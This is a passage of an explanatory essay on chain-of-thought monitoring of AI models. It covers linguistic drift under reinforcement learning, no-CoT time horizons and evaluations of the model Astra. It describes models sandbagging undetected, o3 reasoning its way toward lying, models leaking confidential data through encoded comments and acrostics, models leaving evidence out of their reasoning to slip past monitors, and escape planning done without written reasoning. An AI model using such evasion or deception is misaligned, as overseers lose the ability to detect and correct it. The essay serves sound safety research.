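*Astra is hard to monitor* makes an objection that applies to both Schulz's safety case and the argument from necessity. A model might need written reasoning for a harmful task without needing to write anything that looks harmful. Similarly, someone plotting a revolution would find a notebook useful even if the secret police read it every evening, because they could write down train times but not the plan. Testing the model without written reasoning would then underestimate the danger. A developer would also need to know what the model can do while writing only things that no monitor would flag.

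*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* tests models on difficult medical cases, selected because the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right diagnosis without written reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the chain of thought almost never mentioned this. A model might, for example, need text to convert laboratory values into familiar units, and then take the patient's sex into account in a single run. It would then need the text to reach the diagnosis, but not to use the factor that the monitor is looking for.

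The paper suggests that monitoring will become reliable when the model needs many consecutive runs devoted to the thing being monitored. If so, the necessity argument still holds for an elaborate escape plan, but not for a subtle bias or a one-step decision to cheat. This is only a hypothesis, because none of the paper's experiments tested such cases.

The evidence on Astra fits this argument reasonably well. When evaluators asked Astra to solve a secret mathematics problem alongside its main task, a monitor instructed to look for irrelevant mathematics always caught it. OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can hide reasoning in ordinary text, and concludes that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

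But the range of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning is growing. A model's no-CoT (no chain of thought) time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete without written reasoning 50% of the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. If tasks that can do serious damage fall within a model's no-CoT horizon, the case for relying on readable reasoning fails, even if every chain of thought the model writes is perfectly readable.

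### Overseeing a model without reading its reasoning

Other optimists are less troubled by this because they never put much faith in the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the reasons a model writes can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes how the text can help produce an answer without explaining that answer. Similarly, someone adding a long column of figures might need to write down the digits they carry to get the total, but those digits don't describe how to add.

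Several experiments support this scepticism. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), cutting off the chain of thought at certain steps tended to leave the final answer as good or better, which suggests the model had often already reached that answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 11.8% of cases where a misleading hint influenced the answer, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint.

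A second argument is that a model's thoughts do no harm until it acts on them. To steal its own weights, a model has to send a very large file somewhere, and to sabotage a program, it has to change the code. Developers can record, delay or block these actions, whatever the model was thinking. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that monitors that see only actions will catch most very destructive actions, and reports that such monitors worked better on Astra than on earlier models.

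The third is that researchers are learning to read activations directly. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a method that uses two language models. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. If this worked well enough, an overseer could read an account of reasoning that the model never wrote down.

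But the training doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being true or clear, so they can read as plausible and still be wrong. Redwood Research doesn't count text as readable for its measure of depth if a developer has strongly optimised it to encode activations, because its words may no longer have their normal meanings. The descriptions could therefore drift away from English for much the same reason a chain of thought could.

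Simpler tools may be more useful for now. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues found that probes, small classifiers trained on another model's activations, often did better than language models that read chains of thought. But they chose nine tasks on which a monitor based on GPT-5.2 did poorly, so this doesn't show that probes are better in general. They also call reading the chain of thought one of the best safety techniques available.

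*Monitoring Monitorability* offers a good reply to the complaint that chains of thought are unreliable. A list of a model's actions and the activations at one layer are also incomplete views of the model. Overseers need monitorability, which a chain of thought can have without being a full record. Given the evidence of unfaithfulness, a clean chain of thought doesn't prove that the model did nothing wrong, but chains of thought are still worth reading.

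### When the motive matters

Some misbehaviour involves no clearly wrong action. Suppose a company asks a model to look for security flaws in its software, and the model reports none. It may have missed a flaw, or found one and not reported it. Its actions could be the same in both cases, but the company should respond very differently to each. The same problem arises when a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

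OpenAI found in 2025 that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Korbak, then at OpenAI, said that chain-of-thought monitoring had no good substitute.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to oversee models without their written reasoning, but it isn't conclusive. Overseers can sometimes infer a motive from a pattern of behaviour. If a model fails easy tasks but passes harder ones that need the same skill, they have reason to suspect sandbagging. Activations might also reveal a motive. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal one either, as Astra's undetected sandbagging shows. The case for oversight without it fails only if dangerous intent shows up nowhere else, and researchers haven't established that.

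### Where the two optimistic cases conflict

Developers can monitor both the reasoning and the actions of today's models. OpenAI's production monitor for Astra, for example, reads them together. Developers face a trade-off when keeping the reasoning readable requires giving something up.

A new architecture that reasons better without text would threaten oversight that relies on the necessity argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs for this reason. Someone who relies on monitoring actions and activations could accept such an architecture, as long as those tools worked on it.

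They would also disagree about training. Grading the chain of thought risks teaching a model to hide its reasoning, so those who rely on the chain of thought for oversight want developers not to grade it. But Korbak and colleagues admit that some forms of grading might make models reason more safely, and that a firm rule against grading could block better safety methods. If overseers didn't need the chain of thought as evidence, they would have less to lose by grading it.

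### Questions that divide all sides

Pessimists and both kinds of optimist give different answers to seven questions:

- Does outcome-based reinforcement learning push the text away from readable language, or does pre-training hold it in place? So far each side can point to models that fit its view.
- How much harm can a model do without writing its reasoning down, or while writing only innocent-looking notes?
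- Does readable text stay truthful when training puts pressure on it, even indirectly? Schulz's safety case can tolerate a good deal of unfaithfulness, but not about dangerous plans.
- Can a weaker monitor follow a stronger model? If it can't, a faithful chain of thought in plain English may still be too difficult to check.
- Can people predict what an AI agent will do if they can't read its reasoning? Watching its actions may show what it has done without showing what it is trying to achieve.
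- Can actions, activations and a model's own reports replace the chain of thought, especially as evidence of intent?
- Will developers keep reasoning readable if a less readable design performs better? The necessity argument depends on this, since it applies only to architectures that need text.

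## Does reinforcement learning make reasoning unreadable?

Some models trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning write reasoning that people struggle to read, while others write clear English after broadly similar training, so the training can't be the whole explanation. Researchers have proposed several ways it might cause linguistic drift, the gradual departure of a model's written reasoning from ordinary language. These possible causes need different remedies. For example, removing a penalty on length might stop a model from dropping words to save space, but it wouldn't help with a word that has acquired a private meaning.

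### A reward that ignores wording

Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought during reinforcement learning to a model's activations, because training shapes both only by how they help produce a highly rewarded answer. Rewarding only the final answer does no more to keep the chain of thought readable than it does for activations, which nobody expects to be readable.

When reinforcement learning doesn't reward one wording over another, the wording can drift at random. For example, a model might begin half of its checks with "let me verify" and the other half with "verify now", and do equally well with both. In any batch of attempts, one phrase will appear in more of the successes by chance. Training then makes that phrase more common in the next batch. Over thousands of updates, many such accidents could add up. Because there are far more strange ways to write than normal ones, drift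 that starts from ordinary English will usually make the text stranger.

The model's existing habits slow the drift toward unreadable reasoning, because training can only reinforce phrases the model has written. But this is less of a safeguard than it sounds, because a single training step of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 involves at least 2.7 billion tokens. Even if only half of them are reasoning, a word with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing at each position would come up more than a thousand times.

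Schulz also expects the penalty for straying from earlier behaviour to limit drift. In a common version, the penalty for each token the model writes is

β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

where β is a weight that the developer chooses. Take a word that used to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing at some point in the text and now has a 1 in 2 chance. The logarithm of 500 is about 6.2, so with β at 0.001 (a figure chosen for illustration) the word costs about 0.006, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Fifty such words in one chain of thought would cost about 0.31. A penalty like this makes it expensive to abandon English altogether, but it hardly discourages a few odd words.

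### Penalties on length

A length penalty does push the text in a particular direction. Say a model has to work out whether a traveller can catch a connecting train. One attempt takes 400 tokens. It gives the arrival time, adds the walk between platforms, considers a possible delay and concludes in full sentences that the traveller will make it. Another takes 120 tokens of notes such as "arr 1105, walk 6, dep 1118, ok". Both answers are right. If the developer gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and takes off 0.001 per token, the scores are

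400 tokens: 1 − 0.40 = 0.60

120 tokens: 1 − 0.12 = 0.88

The average is 0.74, and the standard deviation of the two scores is 0.14. Guo and colleagues' method for DeepSeek-R1-Zero subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are

400 tokens: (0.60 − 0.74) ÷ 0.14 = −1

120 tokens: (0.88 − 0.74) ÷ 0.14 = +1

Training would therefore make every token of the clear, correct chain of thought less probable. Without the length penalty, the two attempts would have received the same reward, and the model would have learned nothing from the pair.

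A smaller penalty wouldn't help in this case. With a penalty of 0.00001 per token, the scores are 0.996 and 0.9988, but the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so the advantages are still −1 and +1. Adding a third attempt that gets the answer wrong and scores 0 does change them. With the original penalty, the advantages become about +0.29 for the readable attempt, +1.05 for the short one and −1.34 for the wrong one. Training then reinforces both correct attempts, but the short one more strongly. Under this method, the pressure to be brief is therefore strongest on tasks the model already gets right almost every time.

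Developers can reduce the effect of a length penalty. If they don't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, a small penalty has a small effect. Xiaomi penalises successful attempts only when they exceed a reference length, which leaves some room for full sentences.

A shorter chain of thought isn't necessarily harder to read. If the 280 tokens missing from the second attempt were repetition and false starts, the text is easier to read without them. If they were verbs and articles, a patient reader can fill them in. But if they were steps that the model has learned to do in its activations, the reader can't recover them from the text. A length penalty rewards all three kinds of omission equally.

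Reinforcement learning can favor shorter reasoning even when no developer intended it. Models can handle only so much text at once, and environments often have time limits, so a rambling attempt may fail because it never finishes. A model could learn to drop words for that reason alone. But saving space doesn't explain every odd habit, since DeepSeek V3.2's shorthand often saves no tokens.

Researchers disagree about whether length penalties are a good idea. Some want models to ramble, because a model that learns to choose its words carefully might also learn to choose them to avoid suspicion. Others point out that longer text makes it easier for a model to hide a message by spreading it over many words. The first concern seems more pressing for now, since there is some evidence of compression, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of reasoning concealed in ordinary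 text.

### Leftover phrases

Training can also preserve text that the model doesn't use. Every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit, so training reinforces the whole chain of thought, including parts that contributed nothing. Researchers call this unused text vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that an animal inherits but no longer needs.

A model might decide on loan applications in an environment that secretly rewards it for approving Canadians. Early in training, the model approves a Canadian applicant and explains that she has a steady job. The approval earns a reward, so training also reinforces the remark about her job. Later the model learns to use the applicant's nationality directly when it writes its answer. The remarks about steady jobs may remain, because dropping them wouldn't earn any more reward. When researchers trained a model on a task like this and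 then made it answer without any reasoning, most of its answers stayed the same.

This is less worrying than a secret code, but it can still mislead an overseer. A monitor reading about steady jobs would get a clear explanation that had little to do with the decision. Elsewhere, leftovers might be repeated words or stock phrases that make no sense in context. A length penalty would tend to remove them, so a developer who drops the penalty to prevent compression may see more of them.

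### Words with private meanings

A model could also come to use an ordinary word to mean something else. Each word in the chain of thought becomes input for generating later words, and training can change how the model responds to it. For example, a model might happen to write "harbour" just before rereading its instructions, and the attempts in which it does so might pass more often. Training would then strengthen both the habit of writing "harbour" and the tendency to reread the instructions after it. After enough updates, the word may work as a reminder to reread.

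Ordinary words with private meanings could cause more trouble than abbreviations. A reader can see that "dpt" needs decoding, but may assume that "harbour" refers to a place for ships. But a private vocabulary is hard to learn, because the model has to discover by trial and error both when to write a word and how to react to it.

Researchers can tell leftovers from private meanings by editing the chain of thought and letting the model continue. If they delete a leftover phrase, the answers should stay about the same. If they delete a word with a private meaning, the answers should get worse, and they should also get worse if the researchers replace the word with a close synonym. A word that the model uses in its normal sense should survive the synonym. (Unfamiliar text can disturb a model in its own right, so the researchers would also need to make similar edits to ordinary words for comparison.)

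### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese is an early and well-documented case of drift. The model had learned from text in both languages, and its reward did not discourage switching to a Chinese term halfway through an English sentence.

When DeepSeek trained R1, the more polished successor it also released in 2025, it added a language-consistency reward:

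language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

Guo and colleagues rewarded the model for the share of words in its chain of thought that were in the target language. If the target language were English, a chain of thought with 150 English words out of 200 would score 0.75. They report that this reward reduced language mixing but slightly lowered the model's performance. They accepted the drop in performance because people found the text easier to read.

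That small loss is useful evidence, because developers have published few figures on how much performance they lose by keeping reasoning readable. It could mean that mixing languages helped the model to think, perhaps because some ideas are easier to work with in one language than the other. It could also mean only that a model with two goals does slightly worse at each. In either case, a company in a competitive market accepted the loss. But the reward measures only which language the words belong to, so a chain of thought of random English words would get a perfect score.

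Mixed languages are also one of the easier kinds of drift for today's overseers to handle. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical, and such agents can read both English and Chinese. A person investigating an incident might need a translation, which is easy to get, but no dictionary would help them with words that a model uses in a private sense.

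### Jose's study of 14 models

Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* compared the legibility of 14 models and reported nonsense in the reasoning of R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ. Anthropic's Claude models were notably easier to read than those three. The illegible passages also contained non-English characters. A reader who knew Chinese would have less trouble with some of these, but the nonsensical phrases would be a problem for any reader.

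R1's place among the illegible models is surprising because DeepSeek had made some effort to keep its reasoning clear, first training it on examples of readable reasoning and then using the language reward. If R1 still often wrote nonsense, mild pressure towards readable text may not be enough, at least when that pressure applies only to the choice of language.

Jose also found that the reasoning of larger models tended to be less legible than that of smaller models with the same kind of training, and that legibility fell as questions got harder. Both trends are bad for oversight, because people most need to read the reasoning of capable models doing difficult work. The trend with difficulty has at least two possible explanations. Strange text might be most useful to the model on hard questions. Or hard questions might simply lead to longer chains of thought, which give a stray word more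 chances to appear and to set off others, since the model's earlier output becomes part of its input. If the second explanation is right, the developer might fix much of the problem by choosing tokens less randomly.

To find out whether models use the illegible text, Jose ran a prefill experiment, in which the researcher writes the beginning of a model's response and the model has to continue from there. Jose cut the reasoning off at a legibility threshold, so the model had to answer without the rest. Accuracy fell by 53%. If that is a relative fall, a model that had been getting 80% of the questions right would now get about 38%. Jose takes this as a sign that the illegible text contributes to performance.

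The drop counts against the idea that the removed text was all leftovers, because deleting leftovers shouldn't lower accuracy much. But it is weaker evidence that the model was using a private language, because cutting off a chain of thought also removes any readable steps after the cut and the extra room for computation that any text provides. A fairer comparison would cut legible chains of thought at the same point, or replace the illegible part with a clear paraphrase of the same length. If the paraphrase restored the lost accuracy, the model would have needed the content of the passage but not its strange wording.

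Jose discusses steganography, vestigial tokens and artifacts of training as possible explanations, and all three could be partly right. Steganography fits the details least well, because it is meant to make a hidden message look innocent, and random words in several scripts attract attention.

The models with illegible reasoning still gave coherent answers, so they could still write clearly, and a developer could ask one to explain an obscure passage. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that asking models follow-up questions and showing a monitor the reasoning they write in response improves monitorability. But the explanation is new text, and it may not match what the original passage did.

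### From o3 to GPT-6 Astra

The best-known examples of odd vocabulary come from OpenAI's o3. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published reasoning that o3 had written as it decided to lie about scientific data. Andresen's *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* quotes a passage that includes the phrase "synergy customizing illusions", which no ordinary reader would understand. The researchers could still tell that the model was deciding to lie, so its chain of thought was monitorable in the respect that mattered most to them.

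Researchers can narrow down the cause by counting words like "illusions" in versions of o3 from before and after safety training, on the same tasks. If the words were already common before safety training, a wish to avoid detection is an unlikely cause, because the model hadn't yet been trained against deception. Chance reinforcement or private meanings would be better explanations. If the words became common only during safety training, indirect pressure on the reasoning would be the leading explanation. Researchers would also have to allow for changes in what the model talks about, because a model that has learned to discuss its rules may have good reason to use "disclaim" more often.

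A year later, the complaint about OpenAI's newest model was more about terseness. The UK AI Security Institute reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, summarised the findings in a post quoted by The Stack, describing Astra's raw reasoning as "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret". Readability declined, but reasoning that is sometimes harder to interpret is still far from unreadable. A length penalty could produce this style, and so could Astra's greater ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning.

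Compression also doesn't seem to be the main reason Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. A model can do both in perfect English. If OpenAI had made Astra write in full sentences, a monitor might have followed its reasoning more easily and still missed the incriminating information Astra left out.

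OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase CoT controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought. The researchers treat controllability as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, and it is an even less direct guide to legibility. A model with good control over its chain of thought could write more clearly when asked to, or could hide more.

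Training on model-generated data could also contribute to linguistic drift. The usual argument for expecting readable reasoning is that models learn to write from people, but this becomes less true as developers train on more text written by earlier models. A new model could pick up an older one's shorthand before its own reinforcement learning begins. This is speculative, but if it happens, developers could see drift that the model's own reinforcement learning did not cause.

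*Monitoring Monitorability* found no material decrease in monitorability from reinforcement learning at the frontier scale it tested, which suggests that this training is less harmful than people feared. The finding is compatible with OpenAI's later result, because the two studies measured different things about a year apart, and a model may gain the ability to control its reasoning without using it in ordinary work. Still, the earlier finding makes it hard to argue that outcome-based training routinely ruins chains of thought.

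The newest evidence is more worrying and comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Since publishing *Loss of Oversight* in May 2026, the institute has tracked the properties that monitorability depends on in its tests of frontier models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. This supports the general prediction that oversight will get harder, but it doesn't identify reinforcement learning as the cause. Monitorability can also decline a good deal while the text stays readable.

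### Why is Claude easier to read?

Claude's readable reasoning matters because it seems to show that a company can train a highly capable model that still reasons in plain English, though people draw opposite lessons from it.

On one view, models reason in English by default because they already know it from pre-training. Claude is then the normal case, and models with less readable reasoning are exceptions with specific causes, such as R1-Zero's lack of worked examples or the typing habits that DeepSeek V3.2 probably imitates. If this is right, developers can keep reasoning readable mostly by not interfering with it and by avoiding obvious mistakes such as harsh length penalties.

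On the other view, Claude's reasoning is readable because Anthropic's training pushed it to be. The pressure could have been direct, if Anthropic rewarded clear reasoning or trained the model on many examples of it. It could have been accidental, since Anthropic trained some Claude models on their chains of thought by mistake. Or it could have been indirect, since training Claude to write clear answers may also have made its reasoning clearer, because the same weights produce both. OpenAI, by contrast, aims to avoid putting strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought. If OpenAI's models reason in stranger text because the company has kept to that aim, reinforcement learning may produce odd text when developers don't interfere.

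If the second view is right, the text that is easiest to read would also be the text that developers had shaped most, and training that makes reasoning look good may make it less honest. A garbled chain of thought that nobody has graded could then give overseers better evidence than a fluent one. Comparing Claude with o3 can't settle which view is right, because the companies use different data, tasks, amounts of reinforcement learning and starting models, and any of these could account for the difference.

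The known facts rule out the simplest version of each view. R1's reasoning was illegible even though its training included readable examples and a language reward, so some pressure towards readable text doesn't guarantee it. Accidental grading is a poor explanation for all of Claude's clarity unless it affected every readable Claude model, or later models inherited the style from affected ones. Such inheritance is plausible if Anthropic trains new models partly on text from old ones.

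There is better evidence that deliberate training can repair a damaged chain of thought. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They use the standard measure from information theory:

information = uncertainty about the output before reading the chain − uncertainty after reading it

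If a model answers a yes-or-no question each way half the time, a reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about its answer. If the chain of thought lets the reader predict the answer with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the chain provides about 0.53 bits of information. The method doesn't need a monitor or labels for good and bad behaviour, so it avoids training the model to beat a particular monitor.

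They tried this on three models whose chains of thought had become less monitorable, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. The compression result is encouraging because it suggests that terse reasoning needn't be permanent. But informative text isn't always readable, since a private code could let anyone who knew it predict a model's answers perfectly. Bakker and Anwar also worked with models that researchers had degraded on purpose, and drift from a very long training run may be harder to undo.

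### A training comparison that could settle it

A company could test the two views by taking one pre-trained model and training several copies of it on the same tasks with the same amount of computing power. The copies would differ only in how the training treats the chain of thought:

- One gets a reward for correct results and nothing else.
- One also gets a length penalty.
- One also gets a small reward for readable wording.
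- One has a grader that accidentally sees the chain of thought in a small share of attempts.
- One gets the plain reward, but starts from worked examples of clear reasoning.

The researchers would save versions of each copy throughout training and give samples to the same human and AI readers, without telling them which copy wrote what. The samples should cover both easy and hard questions, since Jose found the worst text on the hard ones. If English is the default, the copy with the plain reward should stay readable even late in training. If Claude's clarity comes from pressure, that copy should become harder to read while those with the readability reward or the leaky grader stay clear. If only the copy that started from clear examples stays readable, both sides are partly wrong, because the starting point of training would matter most.

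Training each copy more than once, with different random starting conditions, would help separate quirks that training reinforced by chance from changes that help the model. The quirks should differ between runs, so that one model overuses "illusions" and another overuses a different word. Helpful changes, such as dropping verbs to save tokens, should recur. Researchers could then apply the editing tests for leftovers and private meanings to the words that stood out.

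Scale is the main difficulty. Drift might appear only after far more reinforcement learning than a university can afford, so a reassuring result from a small model wouldn't prove much about a large one. An alarming result would be more informative, since the larger models in Jose's study tended to be less legible. Companies could start much more cheaply by measuring the legibility of model versions saved from past training runs and publishing the results with a description of every reward applied to the reasoning. This wouldn't isolate the cause as cleanly as a controlled comparison, but it would show when the text changed, and Anthropic could compare Claude models from before and after the accidental grading.

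## How much can models do without writing their reasoning down?

The best models can now answer some mathematics problems that would take a strong student half an hour, without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read. The argument that models have to write out dangerous plans depends on a limit to what they can do without text, and that limit has recently risen faster than the people who measure it expected.

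### Timing a model that writes nothing

A no-CoT time horizon expresses the limit of what a model can do without written reasoning as the time a person would need for the same work. To measure it, researchers need a large set of questions with short answers and an estimate of how long each would take a person. They then make the model answer immediately. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the researchers told Astra to answer from immediate recall, without planning or checking, and to put the answer in the first token of its reply. They also confirmed that Astra had used essentially no hidden reasoning tokens.

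A model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing, so the researchers correct the scores for chance. The usual formula is

corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

With four options per question, a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%. The researchers then fit a curve to the scores, which for Astra amounts to

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^a)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and a sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. In one fit for Astra, h is 18.7 minutes and a is 0.554. By that curve, Astra would still succeed on about 20% of four-hour tasks, but it would reach 80% only on tasks of about a minute and a half. Someone worried about a rare lucky success should therefore look well past the horizon. Someone worried about a covert plan in which every step has to work should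 probably pay more attention to the 80% figure.

Even an accurate horizon is only a lower bound on how much a model can reason without writing it down. Adding 500 meaningless counting tokens to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 points, although filler lowered its score on one of the other tests.

### Astra's jump

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on competition mathematics before its release. OpenAI's Astra system card gives the institute's estimates as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a more than eightfold increase. The institute warned that Astra's figure might be inflated because the model might have seen some of the problems, or close copies of them, during training. This is a serious worry for a test of silent reasoning, because a model that remembers an answer doesn't need to reason. The institute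 also had little time for testing.

Its later figures are similar. In December 2026 it put Astra at about 40 minutes and earlier models at no more than about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. These are the times a strong competition student would need to solve such problems, which many adults couldn't solve at all.

The second estimate comes from the "Think Fast" researchers, whose paper measured silent reasoning on many kinds of task. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* summarises the paper's results. Across 43 benchmarks, the horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019, and GPT-5.5 had reached about three minutes. The researchers forecast 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They now think Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be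 from 8 minutes to an hour. If three minutes was the state of the art in April 2026, when their data ended, yearly doubling would have given about 4 minutes by September. Astra would then be roughly two to three years ahead of the trend.

This estimate is less certain than it looks. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks the researchers gave it, so they had too few tasks hard enough to show where it fails. When they fitted the curve to the real short-answer tasks alone, the horizon was two and a half hours, with a very wide range of uncertainty. They then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail every task, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Adding only three imaginary benchmarks, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, gives 43 minutes. Adding none, and removing the benchmarks on which Astra's performance didn't vary, gives 9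 minutes.

One reader objected that the assumed failures needed their own evidence. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would be surprising if it could do day-long tasks without writing its reasoning down. That seems right, but it doesn't determine how many imaginary tasks to add.

The average also hides a great deal of variation. Among the 16 benchmarks that gave usable horizons, Astra's ranged from 15 seconds on KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle, to 2.6 hours on spotting sabotage in a record of another model's actions. The median was only two or three minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall horizon. (That median is too pessimistic about Astra's abilities, since it leaves out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered.)

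Raw scores on the same benchmarks avoid the trouble with the curve:

| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Harder grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
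| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

The researchers used a different prompt for Astra, which helped it answer without writing out its reasoning. Contamination is also possible because the benchmarks are public, but it would have had to affect many unrelated kinds of task. Astra's ability to work without written reasoning has almost certainly grown a lot, though nobody knows its horizon to within a factor of two.

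It is even less clear what a model could do with half an hour of silent work. One commenter on the estimate thought four minutes was plenty for a person to wonder about escaping and choose a harmless-looking first step. Another thought 15 minutes to an hour was too short for long-term planning against competent monitors. An agent gets a new run with every token, but the finished result of each run reaches the next only as a token. A hundred half-hour runs therefore don't simply add up to fifty hours of thought. An agent could also leave itself information in code or files, though a monitor watching its actions might notice.

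### Shorter notes in ordinary use

A model that can reason without writing its reasoning down might still write it all down. OpenAI checked this for Astra with the test suite from Guan and colleagues, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and doing nothing to encourage Astra to evade monitoring. When it saw only the chain of thought, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, though the gap narrowed as the chains got longer.

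Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, which often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. A hypothetical example shows how length alone can produce a gap. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour when the chain of thought is long and 50% when it is short, whichever model wrote it. If Sol writes long chains on 80% of tasks and Astra on 30%, the monitor catches 82% of Sol's misbehaviour and 62% of Astra's.

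Comparing chains of similar length removes this effect. At longer lengths, the gap largely closed on three of the tests where Astra had done worse: covert side tasks, coding problems that a model can't solve honestly, and health questions with missing evidence. The gap remained on tests of destructive actions and on health questions in which the patient offers an opinion. In those cases, the evaluators' change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them on grounds that looked independent of the change. For example, a patient's guess about an allergy might make the model more likely to diagnose one, while its reasoning cites only the symptoms. Longer reasoning wouldn't help a monitor much if it kept leaving out the guess.

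Wording also mattered on the impossible coding problems. Astra tended to describe a workaround as a normal way of dividing up code, while Sol more openly described it as getting around the constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, and a model could use such euphemisms without any plan to deceive.

As mentioned earlier, action-only monitors did better on Astra, but sometimes this was because Astra hid its misbehavior less well. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse on Astra, so its clearer actions didn't make up for its thinner reasoning.

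A developer can get longer chains of thought from Astra by raising its reasoning effort and paying for the extra tokens. That should help on many tasks. But OpenAI thinks Astra is both less likely to write out its reasoning and less dependent on doing so, and extra text about a problem it has already solved may be little more than commentary.

### Does the model use what it writes?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether outcome-based reinforcement learning makes a model depend on its chain of thought. They cut the chain off after each token and measured how likely the model was to give its eventual answer at that point. They then compared this probability with the one after the full chain:

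causal importance = average, over all cuts, of D(probability after the cut, probability after the full chain)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when the two probabilities are equal. Suppose a chain has 100 tokens. If the model is 95% sure of its answer before it writes anything and stays that sure, the score is zero. If it is 20% sure until token 90 and 95% sure after that, the score is about 0.43, using base-2 logarithms.

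The main experiments trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell during training on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. Where it was close to zero, the model had effectively chosen its answer before it began to reason. The researchers also removed any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning, then checked whether another model could get the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and the question together. This measure fell on 17 kinds of puzzle.

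To find out why, they trained the model to answer directly, with no reasoning. On puzzles where both measures had ended up low, direct training improved accuracy about as much as training with reasoning, or more, so the written reasoning had not been necessary. Both measures rose reliably only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. On a geometry task, for instance, the model learned to write out equations and then use them. On a matrix task, its accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

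These results fit the idea that outcome rewards teach a model to use its chain of thought only when doing so raises its score. If that also holds for large models, each rise in the no-CoT horizon will add tasks on which the model writes a chain of thought but doesn't rely on it. But the models in the study had at most 7 billion parameters and had not previously been trained as reasoning models. A frontier model on a day-long software task must depend on its chain of thought far more than a small model rearranging a matrix does.

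Two remedies raised both measures: a little training on good worked examples before reinforcement learning, and adding the measures to the reward, which did not reduce accuracy. Bakker and Anwar similarly report that their extra training stage made the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer, even in models whose reasoning nobody had degraded. However, these methods don't remove a model's ability to work without text, and changes in architecture can add to that ability.

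### How recurrent depth works

Recurrent depth, also called looping, weakens the necessity argument's premise of a fixed number of layers, because it lets a model use the same layers more than once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model with 22 layers:

1. The model turns each token into a vector, as usual.
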